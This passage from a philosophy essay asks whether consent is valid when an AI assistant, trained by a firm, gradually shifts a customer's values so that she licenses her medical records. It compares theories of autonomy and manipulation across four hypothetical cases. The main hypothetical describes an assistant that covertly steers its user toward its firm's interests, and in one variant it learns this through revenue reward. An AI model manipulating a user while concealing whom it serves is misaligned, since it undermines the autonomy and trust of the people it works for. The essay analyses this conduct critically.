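Permission given in advance also needs a way to end. The man with the coach can stop turning up. Mara's case is harder, because each month's change could make her more willing to accept the next. Religious orders have long faced a similar problem. The Catholic Church requires at least a year as a novice, and then at least three years under temporary vows, before anyone takes permanent ones. At each stage the candidate is asked again whether she wants to continue, and she may leave. But the people asking are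 largely those who have been forming her, so it would help if someone outside the order asked too. In January, Mara could choose her sister for this role and agree that the assistant will stop if her sister thinks it has gone too far.

### Whose values should judge the change?

Even a person who freely chooses to be changed has a problem, because the change may be good by her present values but bad by her later ones, or the reverse. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) made this problem well known. Paul argues that someone who has never had a child can't fully know what having one will be like for her, and that it may change what she cares about. So she can't simply work out which life she would prefer. Paul suggests that she might choose based on whether she wants to discover who she will become.

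This is an attractive way to think about parenthood or joining a convent, but it fits Mara's case badly. The firm may have changed thousands of customers before her and know quite well who she will become, so only she would be discovering it. We could fairly expect a firm that asked permission to change people's values to tell them how earlier customers had turned out, including those who regretted it.

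Richard Pettigrew proposes a different answer in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). On his view, a person should take account of the values she has had, has now and will have, give each a weight, and choose whatever does best on the weighted average. We can try this with the invented scores from the earlier example, where Mara's original values gave the licence −5 and her later ones gave it 4. If her original values have weight *w* and her later ones have the rest, the licence scores

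−5*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 − 9*w*.

If refusing scores 0 either way, she should accept the change and the licence only if her original values get less than four ninths of the weight. With equal weights, the average is −0.5, so she should refuse.

Averaging lets neither the earlier nor the later Mara overrule the other completely, which seems fair when a person is deciding about her own future. It works less well when someone else controls her later values. If the assistant made her so devoted to research that she scored the licence 20 instead of 4, the equally weighted average would rise to 7.5 and she should accept, so the firm would have strengthened its case by changing her more.

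We could avoid this by giving no weight to values that the firm produced to get Mara's signature. But we would first have to decide that those values don't count, and we can't decide that by averaging. Mara might also object if she had lived by them for thirty years and kept them through everything that could have changed her mind.

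## How do the theories judge consent that an AI engineered?

To discount the values that the firm produced in Mara, we need a reason that doesn't also discount the values people get from their friends and their reading. We can look for one by building four versions of Mara's case that follow Pereboom's pattern. These versions don't come from the literature.

### Four routes to one signature

In all four versions, Mara signs the same broad data licence for the same reasons. She cares a great deal about medical research and little about keeping her records private. When she thinks it over, she endorses both her decision to sign and these values.

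In the device case, the firm has secretly added a device to the implant that prevents Mara's migraines. Whenever a worry about privacy is about to outweigh her interest in research, the device weakens the worry. It does this from moment to moment while she reads the licence, and whenever she looks back on having signed. Without the device, she would have stayed as guarded as she had always been.

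In the tutor case, an AI tutor taught Mara from age three to nine. The firm built the tutor to raise people who would one day license their records, so it told her stories about brave patients and praised her for sharing. It did not intervene in her life after that, and thirty years later she signed a license for her records.

The assistant case is the original one, with six months of true facts and well-timed stories.

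In the ordinary case, Mara gets the same values from friends, books and a few accidents, without any involvement from the firm. The firm then sends her the licence, and she signs it.

### The dilemma for consent

An argument like Pereboom's now runs as follows:

1. Nothing that matters to the validity of consent separates the device from the tutor, the tutor from the assistant, or the assistant from ordinary life.
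2. So Mara's consent is valid in all four cases or in none of them.
3. If it is valid in none, it fails even when friends, books and accidents gave her her values, and then almost nobody's consent is valid.
4. If it is valid in all four, it holds even when a device adjusts her reasoning from moment to moment to make her sign.
5. So either almost nobody's consent is valid, or a firm can get valid consent by secretly adjusting a person's reasoning.

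Pereboom accepts the sceptical conclusion about blame, but a sceptical conclusion about consent is much harder to accept. McKenna's hard-line reply suggests starting with the ordinary case and applying the same verdict to the device case. This reply is harder to defend here than in Plum's case. A compatibilist who thinks Plum may be to blame can still say that the neuroscientists wronged him. Someone who thinks Mara's consent is valid in the device case has to say that the firm got what it wanted, a right to use her records.

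Rejecting the opening premise seems better. Pereboom can defend the matching premise about Plum by saying we would excuse him just as readily if nobody had planned his states. Permission is different because it involves two parties. The firm produced Mara's reasons with the device, the tutor and the assistant, while in the ordinary case it only asked. Dougherty's example of the nightclub owner suggests that such a difference can matter even when nothing changes in the person consenting.

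The device case has two faults, one in what the firm did and one in Mara's reasoning. Suppose a tumour, instead of a device, weakened Mara's worries at exactly the same moments. The firm would be innocent, but many people would still doubt the licence, much as they would if Mara had signed it with a high fever. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* discusses similar cases about responsibility, including one by Xiaofei Liu in which a force that isn't an agent changes Plum. With the tutor and the assistant, Mara's reasoning may be fine, and the firm's conduct may be the only thing to object to.

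Buckareff would separate the device from the other cases more sharply. If direct control stops Plum from deciding at all, it also stops Mara from consenting, and her signature is no more valid than a forged one. Her lack of consent in the device case would then imply nothing about the cases with the tutor or the assistant, where she was left to make up her own mind.

### Six accounts compared

Suppose that consent fails whenever a theory implies that Mara's values aren't her own, that someone else is the source of her decision, or that someone has manipulated her. We can then compare the theories of autonomy and manipulation with a view about the receiver of consent, on which whoever engineered a person's reasons can't rely on the consent they led to.

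| Account | Device | Tutor | Assistant | Ordinary life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement now (Frankfurt) | Stands. She approves of the reasons that move her. | Stands. Her values fit together, whoever arranged them. | Stands. She endorses the signature and the values behind it. | Stands. Her attitudes are the same as with the assistant. |
| Mele's 1995 condition | Fails. The device bypasses her judgement, and she can't shed the result while it runs. | Stands. A small child has little capacity for anyone to bypass. | Stands. She used her own judgement throughout. | Stands. Nothing bypassed her judgement. |
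| Christman's test | Probably fails. With the device off, she would disown what it made her think. | Unclear. She might feel used, but she has no earlier adult values to judge by. | Unclear. It depends on how she takes the news about the training. | Stands. Little in this history would trouble her. |
| Causal source (Deery and Nahmias) | Fails. The firm's plan predicts her signature better than her own decision does. | Probably stands. The tutor couldn't adjust to thirty years of later events. | Fails. On the invented figures, the firm's decision scores 95 and hers 60. | Stands. Nothing outside her scores above 20. |
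| Exploited agency (Renzo) | Fails. The firm uses her reasoning while stopping her from weighing her worries properly. | Unclear. It may have taught her a reasonable balance. | Unclear. It used her reasoning, but she may have reasoned well. | Stands. Nobody set out to interfere with her reasoning. |
| The engineer can't rely on it | Fails. The firm that runs the device is asking for the permission. | Fails. The firm had her taught these values so that she would sign. | Fails. The firm trained the assistant to get this signature. | Stands. The firm only asked. |

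Frankfurt's theory does not distinguish between the cases, so on the assumption above he would have to accept Mara's consent even in the device case. He could instead reject the assumption. His theory is about whether she acts freely on values of her own, so he can say that she does and still deny that the firm is entitled to profit from having produced those values.

Mele's condition separates the device case from all the others, provided that none of Mara's earlier attitudes already supported her new balance. Where the condition doesn't apply, her values may still be foreign to her in some other way. On the broader reading of bypassing, which also covers the recruiter and some ordinary teachers, Mara's consent fails in the assistant case too.

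Under Christman's test, whether consent is valid depends on the person. Two customers could have the same six months with the assistant, and one might feel betrayed on hearing about the training while the other doesn't mind. A firm with a million licences couldn't know which were valid without telling its customers about the training and waiting for their answers. That would be inconvenient for the firm, but it isn't obviously a fault in the test.

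The causal-source account gives the strangest pattern, because Mara's consent fails with the device, stands with the tutor and fails again with the assistant. Many people would find the tutor more sinister than the assistant, since it worked on a child for six years. Suppose the tutor raised the number of variations in which she signs from 20 to 50 out of 100. Despite this large effect, her own decision still has the more stable link to the signature, at 60. The tutor's link is less stable because Mara then had thirty years in which things could change her mind without the tutor there to change it back. A tutor with the foresight of the goddess Diana would have planned for those years, and Mara's consent would fail.

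On Renzo's account, the assistant case depends on how well Mara reasoned. If the stories pushed a good question out of her mind, such as who could see where she had been each day, the assistant made her reason less well. A friend's enthusiasm might make someone forget the same question without anyone manipulating her. So the account can distinguish the assistant's influence from ordinary influence only if we can show that Mara got something wrong.

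Pettigrew's essay on the Blog of the APA suggests another way to separate them, based on the resources a person had for making up her mind. In an example he borrows from Iris Murdoch, a woman, M, thinks her daughter-in-law unpolished and undignified. After reflecting more carefully, M sees her as refreshingly simple and spontaneous. Now suppose that a skilful go-between had chosen which memories M dwelt on, leaving out the awkward dinners. We would trust M's new opinion less, even though she had reflected just as carefully. The same is true of Mara's opinion of medical research.

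### Can the engineer ever rely on it?

The view about the receiver gives the neatest result because it separates the device, the tutor and the assistant from ordinary life. It also avoids the main problem with similar views about blame. De Marco and Cyr describe natural forces, such as storms, as the typical problem cases for theories that make responsibility depend on another agent's will. It is quite natural to treat a scientist and a storm differently when judging permission, because a storm cannot ask for access to someone's records.

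As it stands, however, the view is far too strict. A charity that sends a touching letter produces reasons in order to get a donation, and it is entitled to keep the money. A man who spends a spring getting his sister interested in hiking, so that she will agree to a walking holiday, can hold her to the booking. To allow for these cases, we have to add the condition that the person has a legitimate complaint about how the receiver produced her reasons, as in the extended version of Dougherty's principle. The verdict in the assistant case then changes from "fails" to "fails if Mara has a complaint".

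The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation includes two suggestions about what makes manipulation wrong. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, so calling an act manipulation doesn't explain why it is wrong. On her view, we would have to name the right that the firm infringed. Patricia Greenspan thinks that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved, which vary between relationships.

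Greenspan's suggestion fits Mara well. The assistant did her tax return and planned her mother's birthday, so she had good reason to think that it was working for her when it talked about research, but it was working for the other party to the licence. We would object to a solicitor who advised a client to sell her house without mentioning that the buyer was paying him, even if everything he said was true. The charity's letter is different because it comes openly from the people who want the money. Mara's most promising complaint seems to be that she wasn't told whom the assistant was working for, and she could make it without conceding that her values aren't hers.

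A theory that treats Mara's signature as invalid because of what is in her head also invites the sort of criticism that Sarah Skwire made of the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. According to the entry, Skwire thought they called various sales practices manipulative because customers made choices that the two men considered foolish. She accused them of "contempt for the decisions made by people who are poorer". This criticism is less of a worry when the fault is a hidden conflict of interest.

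The complaint is harder to apply to the tutor. Mara's parents trusted it to teach her, so they have a grievance, and so does she. But after living by those values for thirty years, she might find it odd that any company except the firm may rely on her word.

### Published arguments about AI

Very little published work applies the free-will cases to influence by AI, and even less applies them to consent. In *Online manipulation and agential risk*, Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt say that manipulation raises questions about what it takes to act freely and voluntarily, but they mostly set these questions aside to ask whether online manipulation exposes people to dangers of its own.

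The forum post *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* says that an AI that gives a man called Petrov eggs isn't manipulating him if it doesn't know how the eggs will affect what he does. The post adds that the AI doesn't start manipulating him merely by learning the consequences, and that a capable AI will often know in advance what people will decide. This seems right if the AI only knows the consequences. But if it chooses eggs over porridge *because* of the decision they lead to, the example begins to resemble Diana's choice of a zygote.

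Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, comes closer to Mara's case, though his subject is social media. In his main example, a woman spends an evening scrolling through photographs of her friends at parties. An algorithm has learned that people like her click on concert advertisements after seeing such photographs, so it shows her a concert advertisement, and she buys tickets. Graff suggests that the decision to buy may no longer really be her own.

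He doesn't think we should explain this by calling the algorithm manipulative, because most accounts of manipulation require an intention or attitude that he can't find here. Philosophers dispute whether companies have intentions, and the individuals inside a company may not have foreseen the result. He proposes instead that online influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. On his account, a person is autonomous if she can respond to genuine reasons and the reasons she acts on fit her wider commitments and plans.

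Mara's assistant largely meets these two conditions. Medical research is a genuine reason to share records, and by June it fits her commitments. It would not have fitted her January commitments, so we need to know which set counts, which is the same problem that present endorsement faced. Graff's view also concerns the wrongness of running a risk. A firm may do wrong by exposing a million people to an influence that undermines the autonomy of ten thousand. That gives a regulator a reason to act, but we still don't know whether Mara is one of the ten thousand, or whether her licence is valid if she isn't.

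Kanwal and Tran propose design requirements for AI systems. The systems should influence people's values only in ways that keep those values coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in evidence and protected against manipulation, and that leave people empowered under uncertainty. The free-will cases show that the first two requirements offer little protection by themselves, because a hypnotist as thorough as Nora's could produce values that are coherent and endorsed. Protection therefore depends mostly on the requirement about manipulation, which is also the hardest to define.

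### Changing one feature of the assistant case

Suppose Mara's records go only to the innocent university hospital, and never to the firm. Frankfurt's, Mele's and Christman's verdicts stay the same, because they depend on Mara and her history. The causal-source verdict also stays the same, since the firm is still the source of her signature. It is strange that this should count against the hospital, which suggests that who may rely on a decision doesn't depend in any simple way on who its source is. On Renzo's account, whether the assistant manipulated her doesn't depend on who gets the records. The verdict changes only on the view about the receiver, which now allows the hospital to use the records.

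The hospital may act on the patient's consent only while it doesn't know how the assistant influenced her. Pettigrew says that a surgeon does wrong by operating if he knows that the patient's family threatened to cut her off unless she signed. A hospital that learns about the assistant is in a similar position, though what the assistant did is less clearly wrong. Pettigrew would probably not fully excuse even a hospital that didn't know. In his other example, the surgeon didn't create the ideology that shaped the patient's choice, yet Pettigrew still finds fault with her consent.

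Now suppose that in January the firm sent Mara a notice saying it had trained the assistant to encourage her to license her records, and she kept using it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, treat manipulation as hidden influence, so their view gives much less reason to call this manipulation. Radim Belohrad, who thinks a manipulator always projects intentions other than his real ones, would have to agree. Mara also can no longer complain of a concealed conflict of interest, and the view about the receiver may now let the firm rely on her signature. Christman's test becomes easier to pass, because she knew the main fact about her history while it was happening and didn't object.

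The causal-source verdict could also change. If the notice made Mara wary and cut the number of variations in which she signs from 95 to 55, her own decision, at 60, would again have the more stable link. If she still signed in 95, the verdict would not change. Frankfurt's and Mele's verdicts stay the same, and on Renzo's account we would still have to ask whether the assistant made her reason badly.

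A notice may protect people less than it seems to. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) doubt that people can resist social robots even when they know how the robots work. They compare this to the way people grow attached to film characters they know don't exist. One robot they describe got people to help it for nearly 30 per cent longer by using a script matched to their cultural background. Much of their evidence concerns robots with bodies, which they think affect people more strongly than characters on a screen, so it may not apply to Mara's assistant. But they also mention that when Replika, a companion chatbot, stopped holding erotic conversations in 2023, some users were so upset that the company posted information about suicide prevention.

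The timing of the notice matters too. In January, Mara cares about privacy and might read it closely. By June, when the licence arrives, she may remember it only as something that used to bother her. A notice on the day she signs, with an easy way to talk to somebody else first, would be more useful than one in January.

Suppose next that the licence benefits Mara because researchers find an early sign of heart disease in her records and her doctor treats it in time. This changes few verdicts. Her values still came about in the same way, and if the firm was the source of the signature before, it still is. Renzo's objection also covers manipulation for the victim's own good. Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition is an exception because it requires the manipulated person to fall short in ways that typically aren't in her self-interest, or aren't likely to be in the present context. On that definition,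 Mara might no longer count as manipulated if sharing medical records usually helps the people who share them, though one lucky discovery wouldn't be enough.

According to the encyclopedia entry, few philosophers, if any, hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms the victim. It is even clearer that consent doesn't depend on whether the person benefits. A neighbour who borrows a car without asking and returns it with new tyres has still taken it without permission. Likewise, the benefit to Mara affects what she is likely to do when she finds out and how much the firm owes her, but it doesn't change what she agreed to or why.

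Finally, suppose nobody designed the assistant to persuade, and it learned to use the stories only because the firm rewarded it for revenue. Frankfurt's, Mele's and Christman's verdicts do not change. The causal-source verdict need not change either, since Mara would sign in just as many variations. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* notes that Deery and Nahmias's view can apply to some cases without a manipulator. Renzo's account no longer supports an objection, because it requires someone to interfere intentionally.

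Other philosophers would still call this manipulation. Jessica Pepp and three colleagues proposed in 2022 that a feature of a machine can be manipulative if the machine has it partly because it tends to influence people in a certain way. Graff finds this promising because it separates the algorithm from Brandon. If Brandon had happened to suggest the concert while his friend was feeling low, the effect of her mood wouldn't explain his message. But the assistant's stories are there because they lead people to sign. Graff objects that we often can't explain what a complex learning system does, but we may not need to explain each sentence. If a firm retrained the assistant without rewarding revenue from licences and the stories stopped, that would be good evidence of why they had been there.

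The same theory faces a more serious difficulty. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a short statement of it, counts an influence as manipulation only if it tends to bypass people's rational decision-making. Mara reasoned her way to the licence, so the theory can fail to count her case as manipulation even though it doesn't require intent.

For the view about the receiver, much depends on what the firm knew. Marcia Baron thinks that someone can manipulate by pursuing an aim while being reckless about how they achieve it, and a firm that rewards revenue without checking how its assistant earns it looks reckless. Suppose Mara signs in March, and in May an engineer notices that customers who hear about patients sign far more licences. Until May, the firm could perhaps say that it took her signature in good faith, but in June it still has her records and knows how it got them.
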